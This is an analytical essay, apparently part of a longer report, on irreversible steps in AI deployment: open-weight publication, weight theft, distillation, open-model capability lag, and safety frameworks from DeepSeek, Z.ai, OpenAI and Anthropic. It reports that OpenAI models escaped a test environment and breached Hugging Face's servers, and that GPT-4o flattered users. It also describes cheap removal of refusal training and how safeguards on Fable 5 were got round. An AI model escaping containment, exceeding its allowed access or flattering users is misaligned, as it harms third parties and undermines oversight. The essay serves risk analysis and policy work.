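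ANS-8.10 would not have allowed Tokaimura to rely on a single safeguard, since no shielding protected the workers. But its caution about instructions covers only "inadvertent" departures, and the workers poured the solution into the tank on purpose, although they didn't understand the danger. A narrow column stays safe even when people ignore their instructions, but only if they have to use the column. JCO's staff could bypass it because a wide tank stood nearby and was easier to work with. The safest arrangement would have had no wide vessel within reach of the solution.

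The Tokaimura plant had no dedicated criticality alarm, because JCO and the regulator had both concluded that such an accident was not credible. They assumed that everyone would follow the procedures. On 18 June, the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its rules for fuel plants. According to Power Magazine, the proposal would exempt a plant from the alarm requirement if its operator can show that the laws of physics make criticality not credible. A plant that handles only natural uranium in ordinary water could probably qualify. The Tokaimura plant could not have qualified, since only its procedures kept the solution out of the wide tank.

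## Published, stolen and copied AI models: what can be undone

A company that hosts a dangerous AI model can switch it off, but it can't undo what people have already done with the model's answers. Emergency teams at Tokaimura were in a similar position, since they could still stop the chain reaction but could not undo the radiation doses the workers had received. A company that has published the model's weights can't switch the model off either.

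### From a training run to a public download

A developer loses some control at each of four steps:

| Step | What the developer can still do | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Stop the run and delete the weights | The expense, and what its staff have learned |
| Internal use | Shut the model down or limit its tools | Anything the model has done outside the company |
| Hosted release | Change the model, ban users or withdraw it | Answers already given, and what people did with them |
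| Open-weight release | Publish a better version and warn users | Every copy that people have downloaded |

A model that can use tools can do harm outside the company before any release, even though internal use looks almost as safe as training. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models. They carried out more than 17,000 actions there, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026). Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, but OpenAI still controlled the models, so it could tighten its tests and restrict what the models could reach.

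The last step is also the only one that can't be reversed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can publish the weights of a hosted model whenever it likes, but can't turn an open-weight model back into a hosted one. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes the open-weight GLM models, so at least one major publisher of weights accepts that publication is final.

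### Two hosted models that were withdrawn

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April, and the rollback took about a day. OpenAI says that its pre-launch tests and a small user trial had looked good, although some of its expert testers had felt that something was off. The response lag was about four days, most of which OpenAI spent finding out that it had a problem.

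The rollback could not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice that weekend, for example by stopping a medicine. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. If the update led one in a million of them to make a harmful decision, that would be 500 people, and no measure of how well ChatGPT worked in May would include them. Some people may have suffered lasting harm even though the system recovered, as with the death in the factory.

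The second case began on 12 June 2026, when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards. They had used the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls*.

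Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days, with a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. A developer can make such a repair only if every user must go through its servers.

The suspension may not have prevented much. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities the company had been shown as minor and already known. Anthropic later said that several weaker models could also find them, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. But Moonshot has published the weights of other recent Kimi models, and if K2.7 is as capable as Anthropic says, suspending Fable 5 would have kept the ability to find these vulnerabilities from very few people.

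Both withdrawals were also easy to reverse. Fable 5's customers got the model back after nearly three weeks, so a false alarm about a hosted model usually does only temporary harm.

### What happens to published weights

Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer see who is using the model or for what. The developer may therefore never learn that somebody has misused it.

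People have tried to withdraw published models. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI, published a model he had trained on posts from an abusive internet forum. Hugging Face soon blocked downloads, but people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times. Suppose the authorities could trace a thousand copies and had a 99 per cent chance of deleting each one. On average ten would survive, and anyone who had one could put the model back online the same day.

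People can also change their copies of a model. One person who removes the safeguards can share the result with many others who could not have removed them themselves. Tse and colleagues note that people can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it further on ordinary, harmless data, and they may not notice. If the developer finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it.

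Licences do little to slow the spread of published models. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited military use. New models also spread quickly. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

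### Safeguards inside the weights

Since the developer cannot monitor copies, any protection has to be in the weights. The usual protection, refusal training, is cheap to remove. Meta used about 1.7 million hours of processor time to train the largest version of Llama 2. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed that model's refusal training for less than $200, and it then refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests in their tests.

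Some newer models hardly need such treatment. According to The Decoder, the British and American government AI testing institutes found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2026 model, did not stop it from helping with offensive hacking.

Refusal training discourages a model from using dangerous knowledge but leaves the knowledge in place. Developers can instead remove the knowledge from the training data, which leaves less for anyone to recover. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this by filtering out text related to biological weapons and then training models with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch. They then tried to put the knowledge back, as an attacker would, by training the filtered models further on relevant text. The models resisted through 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as long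 as models protected by methods applied after training. The researchers saw no harm to the models' other abilities from the filtering.

Those 300 million tokens are only about 0.05 per cent of the 550 billion that the models were originally trained on, so the experiment does not show what a well-funded attacker could do. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied with the question. Filtering suits some dangers better than others. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous pathogens and still have a good general model, but the code that makes a model useful to programmers also teaches it much of what a hacker needs.

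In a third approach, tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attacks while training the model and adjusts the weights so that further training fails to restore the dangerous ability. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their version withstood attacks of up to 5,000 training steps. Later that year Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested that defence and another, and found that they could often defeat the defences by making small changes to how they ran the attacks.

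An attacker who has the weights can try as many variations as they like without being seen, and needs only one to work. A result such as "5,000 steps" therefore covers only the attacks that the researchers thought of. The allowance for unknown errors in criticality calculations had the same difficulty, although no attacker was searching for those errors.

### Leaks, theft and copying from answers

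Weights can also become public against the developer's wishes. In February 2023 Meta offered a model called LLaMA to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly online. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but others kept circulating. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked one of Mistral's models online. In both cases the weights came from people who had permission to use them.

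In other known thefts from AI companies, the thieves took something other than models. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and read about its technology but did not reach the systems that hold its models, the *New York Times* reported in 2024. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took files about AI chips and the software that runs them, and a jury convicted him in January 2026.

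It is hard to know whether anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice a theft, and neither the owner nor the thief has much reason to announce it. A lack of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that weights are safe. In a 2024 study, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described 38 ways attackers could get access to weights.

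Stolen weights are as hard to recall as published ones, but at first only the thief has them. A government that stole a model to get ahead of its rivals would want to keep it secret, so small criminal groups might never get it. But the thief may be far more dangerous than the average person who downloads an open model, and the developer may not know it needs to respond.

Someone who cannot get a model's weights can still copy part of what it does. In a process called distillation, they send the model many questions, collect its answers, and train another model to give similar ones. This works because a good answer shows how to solve the problem, so the second model can learn from it with much less computation than it would need to find a solution by trial and error.

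The Chinese company DeepSeek has published figures on this from its own models. It trained smaller models on 800,000 examples, most of them written by its large R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's size, solved 72.6 per cent of the problems on a difficult mathematics test. R1 solved 79.8 per cent, and another 32-billion-parameter model, trained by trial and error instead, solved 47 per cent.

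Distillation transfers only abilities that show up in the answers collected, and the second model has to be fairly good to begin with. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trails the leading American models by so much on the hardest hacking tasks, although this is an inference from the results.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this to its Claude models, through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the companies gained. But if the accusation is right, even hosted release is partly irreversible, because closing the accounts doesn't take back the answers the companies already have.

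### How far open models trail closed ones

Publishing a model is permanent, but it may make less difference if open-weight models soon match whatever closed models can do. Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one score. By that score, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch's researchers measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The difference in score averaged 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

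"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5 per cent of recalculations from resampled data. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, which is lower than the 153.5 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. The true lag may be longer still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones, and closed developers do not always release their best models.

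The lag also varies between abilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute measured the lag in hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no active defenders, so neither result shows how the model would do against a well-protected company.

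CAISI, the American government's counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate for its successor, GLM-5.3.

| Ability | Open models measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General (Epoch AI) | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
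| General (Epoch AI) | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| Hacking (AISI) | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend, because the general lag grew slightly while the lag AISI measured in hacking shrank, and the two groups use different tests. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

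### Would the capability have spread anyway?

Suppose a company is about to publish model weights that will help criminals, and another company would publish an equally capable model four months later regardless. The first release is permanent, but it adds only four months of damage, because the damage after that would have happened anyway.

This changes the best margin a great deal. In the earlier example with normal errors, the best margin for a permanent harm was 63 per cent. The table repeats that calculation, with the same 3 per cent discount rate, for different beliefs about what happens if the company holds back.

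| If this company holds back | Extra cost of crossing the limit (D) | Tolerable chance | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else ever publishes | 136 | 0.7% | 63% |
| 10% chance that nobody does, otherwise four months later | 15 | 6% | 36% |
| Another company publishes six and a half months later | 2.2 | 31% | 10% |
| Another company publishes four months later | 1.4 | 42% | 4% |

Someone who is sure the capability will spread within months has almost no reason to keep a margin, but someone who sees even a one-in-ten chance that it won't should keep more than half of the original margin. The lag measurements can't show who is right, because they cover a period when several companies kept publishing.

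The lag depends on release decisions. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 was level with the best closed models of February 2026, and the other open model in the comparison, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, was level with Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. If Z.ai had not released GLM-5.2, the best open model in the comparison would have been V4-Pro, about ten weeks further behind. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and the few others at this level had also held back, the lag would have kept growing. Each company can truthfully say that its own release shortens the lag by only a few weeks, but the capability is public only because of their combined releases.

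The same reasoning can raise the accepted level of danger step by step. Zhang describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before publishing its weights in August 2025. On a test of practical biological knowledge, it scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model, and other open models of the time did about as well. OpenAI concluded that publication might add a little to what open models could already do, and went ahead. That decision may have been reasonable by itself, but if ten releases in a row are each 5 per cent more capable than the best model already available, the tenth is 63 per cent more capable than the best model available before the first.

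Closed developers also influence the lag. If distillation helps open models catch up, a developer can lengthen the lag by limiting a powerful model to a few trusted customers instead of offering it to the public.

Another reply is that a few months can matter a lot if defenders use them to repair the weaknesses that a new model can exploit. The table leaves out these repairs and assumes that damage continues at a steady rate. Suppose repairs begin when the closed model appears and halve the possible damage every six months (an invented figure). An open model that arrives four months after the closed one then does 37 per cent less damage over its lifetime than one that arrives at the same time. A delay of six and a half months reduces the damage by 53 per cent.

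Some evidence suggests that defenders use the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a sharp rise in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos appeared. But a disclosed vulnerability also helps attackers until users install the fix. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore gain less from the lead a closed model gives them if they deliver updates slowly.

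### What running costs and age change

Anyone with a copy of a model still needs enough hardware to run it. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 21 of the largest graphics cards sold for home computers. Tse and colleagues argue that this need for hardware concentrates the risk from the biggest open models among well-resourced groups.

People can lower this barrier by renting computers by the hour. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' list prices. V4-Pro got less far than the others, but an attacker could make about seventy attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. The barrier also falls over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match the best models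 from a year earlier or less.

Old models also lose their importance because better ones replace them. Falcon-40B was among the best open-weight models when it came out in May 2023. It scores 103.5 on Epoch AI's index, 48 points below Kimi K2.6. Its weights are still available, as are those of the leaked LLaMA, but an attacker would now gain very little from either. Publishing them was irreversible, but whatever danger they added has mostly disappeared.

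That danger shrank partly because newer open models took over, so the total danger from open models may not have fallen. An old model becomes harmless only when defences improve enough to stop it. Defences against hacking can improve quickly where people update their software, but slowly in places such as hospitals with old equipment. Biological weapons are a harder case, because a method for making a pathogen still works after a newer model comes out, and vaccines take much longer than browser updates to reach everyone. Published weights that can provide such a method could stay dangerous for decades, so the harm might be effectively irreversible even though most published models soon become obsolete.

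### Defenders who need the weights

After the break-in of July 2026, Hugging Face used an open-weight GLM model to work out what OpenAI's models had done on its servers. It did so because the safeguards on commercial models usually block the questions that investigators need to ask, since a request to analyse an attack can look much like a request to plan one. An open-weight model also lets a defender keep passwords and customer records on its own machines while it investigates.

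Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right about different defenders. Hugging Face's engineers can start using a new model in a day, but a small hospital has to wait for a vendor to sell it a product.

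Narrower models may give defenders much of the benefit with less risk. Cisco has published the weights of its Antares models, which search code for vulnerabilities. Attackers could still use such a tool to find weaknesses before defenders do.

Researchers also need weights, because some work on how models function requires examining the numbers inside them, which users of a hosted model can't do. The experiments on filtering and tamper-resistant training depended on having the weights too, so without open models researchers would know less about how to make them safe. But much of this research can use smaller or older models, so it is a weaker argument for publishing the most capable ones.

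Hosted access can meet some of these needs. After the break-in, OpenAI added Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations access to its models for cyber defence. The developer can end such access if someone abuses it, but this also makes defenders depend on the decisions of the developer and its government. According to AISI, one benefit of open-weight models is that no provider can change or withdraw them once people rely on them. A security team that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access on 12 June 2026, with no warning and no date for its return.

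## How AI rules set margins for steps that cannot be undone

A developer can withdraw a hosted model within days, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded or stolen. A company that took this difference seriously would demand stronger evidence before publishing a model's weights than before hosting it, and would prepare its defences against theft early. Several recent policies treat these steps differently, but they are much less clear about how large the difference should be.

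### A lower trigger for open weights

Concordia AI and Z.ai published the most detailed rules for releasing weights in November 2026. The rules, by Tse and colleagues, take their limits from a general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The framework's "red lines" are unacceptable outcomes in areas such as hacking, biological weapons and mass manipulation. Its "yellow lines" are early warning signs that require a developer to strengthen its safeguards, so they work as triggers. Hosted and open-weight models share the same red lines, but the margin has to differ because most safeguards stop working once the weights are public.

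To set that margin, a developer considers four things:

- the deployment environment, meaning where people will run the model and under whose supervision
- the threat sources, meaning who or what could cause harm with it
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model can do without added safeguards
- societal resilience, meaning how well society can withstand the harm and recover

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no formula for this comparison and recommend a holistic judgement.

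The rules let testers judge a hosted model as users will meet it, with its refusals and monitoring in place, but require them to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could get out of it through further training. Suppose the limit on a hacking test is 60 points (the figures are invented), and a model scores 50 as released and 65 after a skilled team trains it further. The company may host this model but not publish its weights. If further training always added 15 points, an open-weight model would in effect reach the limit with a score of 45 as released.

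Those 15 points make up for the loss of the safeguards, and the company would need them even if it could recall every copy a month later. An allowance for permanence would be added to them, for example by requiring the retrained model to score below 55. Tse and colleagues give two reasons for such an allowance: estimates of an open model's risk are less certain because nobody knows how long its safeguards will last, and the developer can't revise the decision. But they don't say how large the allowance should be, so two companies could both follow the framework and choose margins of 5 and 25 points.

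The retrained score is also, strictly, only a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, although Tse and colleagues argue that simulated attacks put a tighter upper bound on a model's worst behaviour than ordinary questioning does. Someone with better training methods may get 70 points out of the same weights next year, when the developer can no longer withdraw them.

Societal resilience can also change. Tse and colleagues note that publishing weights may increase it by helping defenders, and that the same model can be above the threshold one year and below it another. They judge resilience at the time of release. But the weights stay available even if resilience later falls, for example because hospitals cut their security budgets, so a cautious developer would use the lowest resilience it expects while the model is still useful to attackers.

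The result of the assessment puts the release in one of three zones:

| Zone | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Green | Publishes the weights, with documentation, if the risk is acceptable even for maliciously altered versions |
| Yellow | Releases the model in stages, gives access only to vetted users, or hosts it while deciding about the weights |
| Red | Suspends the release until a new evaluation |

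The effect of permanence is clearest in the yellow zone, where the risk is moderate. If the model is hosted, the developer can respond with identity checks and filters. These safeguards no longer work once the weights are published, so the developer of an open-weight model has to replace publication with a step it can still reverse. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can only help others prepare.

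Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers periodically review whether a series of acceptable releases has added up to an unacceptable risk. They set no limit on the total risk, although one is needed when the harm would be permanent, as the earlier example of fifty decisions with a 1 per cent risk each showed.

### DeepSeek's documented margin

In an earlier account of its training methods, DeepSeek wrote that "we publicly release all model weights". Twelve companies had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and none of them was Chinese. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral.

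On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of a new policy. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the policy covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and DeepSeek will assign each model a separate tier in each area. A model with mediocre overall results can therefore be in the top tier for hacking. ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* lists the conditions for each tier.

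| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Main conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passing the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against the red lines, strict safeguards and approval, with a staged release as an option |
| L3 | Level with or above the global frontier | Analysis against the red lines and a documented, sufficient safety margin |

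DeepSeek tests every model it may publish, and it runs those tests without the filters that protect its website because the filters don't come with the weights. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve publication from L2 upwards. Its members come from teams including management, safety, legal and product, and it can invite outside experts, as Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*.

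DeepSeek defines the margin as the distance between the residual risk that remains after all safeguards and the red line. The definition is clear, but the policy requires only that the margin be "sufficient", and the company keeps the record of it internally. Nuclear engineers, by contrast, have to justify any departure from their 0.05 margin to a regulator. The red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, so DeepSeek also has to allow for uncertainty about where the limit is.

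Suppose, again with invented figures, that the red line is a 1 per cent yearly chance that the model contributes to a catastrophe. DeepSeek's experts estimate the chance at 0.4 per cent, and their estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two. Under the ICES formula, the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence would be about 1.3 per cent, so the margin would be too small. The estimate would have to fall to about 0.3 per cent, or to about 0.2 per cent with the stricter tolerance calculated earlier for permanent harm.

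The tiers are also relative, so a model in L3 drops to L2 as soon as another company's hosted model overtakes it, even though the model is no less dangerous than before. DeepSeek would still have to analyse it against the red lines but would no longer have to document a margin. If the frontier keeps moving quickly, DeepSeek could avoid documenting a margin by waiting a few months.

This relative standard is defensible for the boundary between L1 and L2. Weights that anyone can already download will stay available, so publishing a weaker model adds little. The same reasoning doesn't work between L2 and L3, where the comparison is with hosted models. Developers can monitor, repair and withdraw those models, so the release of a better one is a poor reason to relax the conditions for a step that nobody can reverse.

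If DeepSeek can't show a sufficient margin, it may delay publication, substitute another version or restrict some of the model's abilities, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. DeepSeek assesses its website and paid service separately, so it could still sell access to the model. This makes a false alarm much less expensive, except for customers who have to keep confidential data on their own machines. They would have to use open models from companies such as Alibaba or Moonshot instead.

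So far the policy hasn't stopped DeepSeek from publishing any model, but it is a real change for an industry that rarely publishes its safety test results. Actualno reports that in an October 2026 count of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6 per cent, or about 31. Liu cautions that it is not yet clear whether companies will enforce their own commitments when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

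### How OpenAI and Z.ai decided to publish

OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss in August 2025 is the best-documented example of judging a model by its worst possible version. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe how they trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing dangerous requests, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

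They compared the results with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below "High", the level at which its policy requires additional safeguards. That result and the small gain over existing open-weight models contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

OpenAI did the equivalent of comparing the score of 65, rather than 50, with the limit in the invented hacking test, which is much stricter than the usual comparison. But the threshold was the same "High" level that OpenAI used for its hosted models, so all of the extra caution was in the measurement. OpenAI announced no further margin to account for being unable to take the weights back.

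gpt-oss may also have been close to the threshold. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it warned that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats. In July, 19 days before publishing gpt-oss, it began treating ChatGPT agent, a hosted product, as "High" in biology as a precaution. gpt-oss was weaker than o3, which was reassuring but didn't put it far below the threshold.

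In August 2026, Z.ai took a staged approach to releasing GLM-5.3. It said people could use the model for harm as well as good, so it first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through its servers. Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations and other preparations, according to Tse and colleagues.

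Each step before publishing the weights was reversible, so Z.ai could learn from use without committing itself. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw that would do 100 units of damage after publication. A trial stage that finds half of such flaws prevents 2.5 units of damage on average, so it is worthwhile if the delay does only 1 unit of harm. But this holds only if the company is willing to withhold the weights when it finds a flaw. If it would publish anyway, the trial does little except give defenders some time to prepare.

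Tse and colleagues don't report what the partners found or what result would have stopped publication. Z.ai also helped write the framework that presents the release as a good example. The account doesn't show whether the partners ran the obvious test of whether GLM-5.3 could turn software fixes into attacks. Epoch AI later found that it could do this with Firefox.

Worst-case training shows what a determined attacker could do in areas the developer already worries about, while a trial with real users can reveal uses that nobody thought to test. A developer could do both before publishing, since neither commits it to going ahead.

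### Rules that cover more than publication

Most companies' policies deal mainly with hosted models. When they mention whether harm is permanent, this tends to determine which risks count rather than how wide the margin is.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives five criteria for the risks OpenAI tracks most closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could already do, and the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

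The last criterion covers harm that is either instantaneous or irremediable. Instantaneous harm leaves people no time to respond after it begins, as in a nuclear chain reaction, while irremediable harm may leave plenty of time but no feasible way to repair the damage. Either property is enough to put a severe risk on the list, and OpenAI then uses the same two levels for both. At "High" it needs sufficient safeguards before it releases a model, and at "Critical" it also needs them during development. An irremediable harm therefore doesn't get an earlier trigger than an instantaneous one that people could repair.

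The criterion also has no deadline for repair. Suppose AI gradually damaged people's trust in elections, and a country could restore it in twenty-five years. Someone could call this harm remediable, although many voters would die before trust was restored. The Antarctic treaty's limit of two or three decades partly avoids this argument.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which experts completed in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign it define tiers of risk and include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to suit the risk and allow for three uncertainties: a model may become more capable after the assessment, tests may miss some of its abilities, and people may get round the safeguards.

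All three are sources of error, and the code leaves companies to decide how much margin they need. A company can widen the margin because the harm is permanent, but the list of uncertainties includes no instruction to do so. Elsewhere, the code lists harm that is "difficult or impossible to reverse" among the features that help companies decide whether a risk is systemic. Tse and colleagues point out that releasing weights has this feature.

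The code also exempts a model from its security commitment if the weights of a more capable model are already public. This exemption resembles DeepSeek's L1 tier, and both make sense because there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one.

Companies that sign the code also have to estimate when their models will reach higher tiers of risk. METR's (2025) template policy, which is based mainly on the code, includes a section for these timelines. These forecasts are especially useful for security against theft, because that security takes a long time to build.

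### Security that has to be ready first

A developer controls when it publishes a model's weights, but not when someone tries to steal them. The weights can be stolen as soon as training produces them, so security has to be in place before the model becomes dangerous. Security added after a theft protects only later models. Even an unfinished model can be worth stealing, because a thief with enough computers can continue the training.

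The RAND study that listed 38 routes to a model's weights also defines five security levels, each by the attackers it should stop. The study roughly estimates what such attackers might spend on one operation.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
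| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies | $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agencies' highest-priority operations | $1 billion |

The higher levels can involve redesigned hardware, isolated networks and far fewer people with access. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

Suppose a company needs 12 months to move up one security level, but expects its models to reach the next capability threshold in 6. It should have started six months ago. It can now either hold the model back for six months or train it behind defences it considers too weak. If the chance of theft is 1 per cent a month, six months behind the weaker defences carries about a 6 per cent chance of a permanent loss.

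A margin long enough for testing can be much too short for construction. Anthropic's early policy aimed for a buffer of six times the effective compute. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that buffer lasts less than nine months. Nearly seven months could pass before the next test, leaving two months to act. Allowing for 12 months of construction and the same gap between tests would require a buffer of 48 times the effective compute.

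Forecasts can also be wrong. If the standard error of the company's forecast is 6 months, and it accepts a 5 per cent chance of being late, it should start construction when it expects the threshold to be about 22 months away. If it accepts only a 0.73 per cent chance, because theft is permanent, it should start about 27 months ahead. Both figures include 12 months for construction. Better forecasts could shorten only the remaining 10 or 15 months, which allow for error.

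The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, roughly matching RAND's levels, from around SL2 for helping people with biological weapons to around SL4 for automating AI research. The company also sets alert thresholds, so that its tests should give a warning before a model reaches the capability. This allows for a model's progress between tests, but it helps against theft only if the warning comes early enough to finish building the recommended security.

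In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger security and other safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before it was certain the model needed them, because it couldn't rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons. The measures, which it had prepared in advance, were meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers outside governments, but not the most capable state agencies.

### When a company won't wait for its safeguards

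A promise to pause training can make up for a trigger that comes too late. If security will take another six months and the company stops training a more capable model until the security is ready, the indicator stays where it is. Without that promise, the margin has to cover all the time needed to build the security.

Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and dropped it in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it committed to publishing plans for improving its safeguards and regular reports on the risks of its models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that no one would benefit if Anthropic stopped while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic also argued that one company couldn't meet some of the highest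 safety requirements alone, and cited RAND's conclusion about SL5.

Chris Painter of METR replied in the same article that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Outsiders learn more from a published risk report than from a broken promise, but the report leaves the decision to managers under pressure to continue. A rule written in advance is meant to relieve them of that decision.

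The strength of Kaplan's argument depends on the harm. If a rival will soon publish equally dangerous weights, a pause prevents only a few months of damage, as the earlier calculations on spreading capabilities showed. If the rival will only host its model, stealing Anthropic's weights could still give a criminal group something it couldn't get elsewhere, so Anthropic's security matters even though the race continues. Google DeepMind accepts part of the competitive argument, noting that one company's security is worth much less if others don't protect their models equally well.

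Companies have since delayed work without a binding promise to do so. Liu reports that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027 to have more time for safeguards. OpenAI also said in November that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards. These delays show that leading companies can tolerate a short pause. They are weaker evidence that companies could tolerate a year-long pause, which major security work might require.

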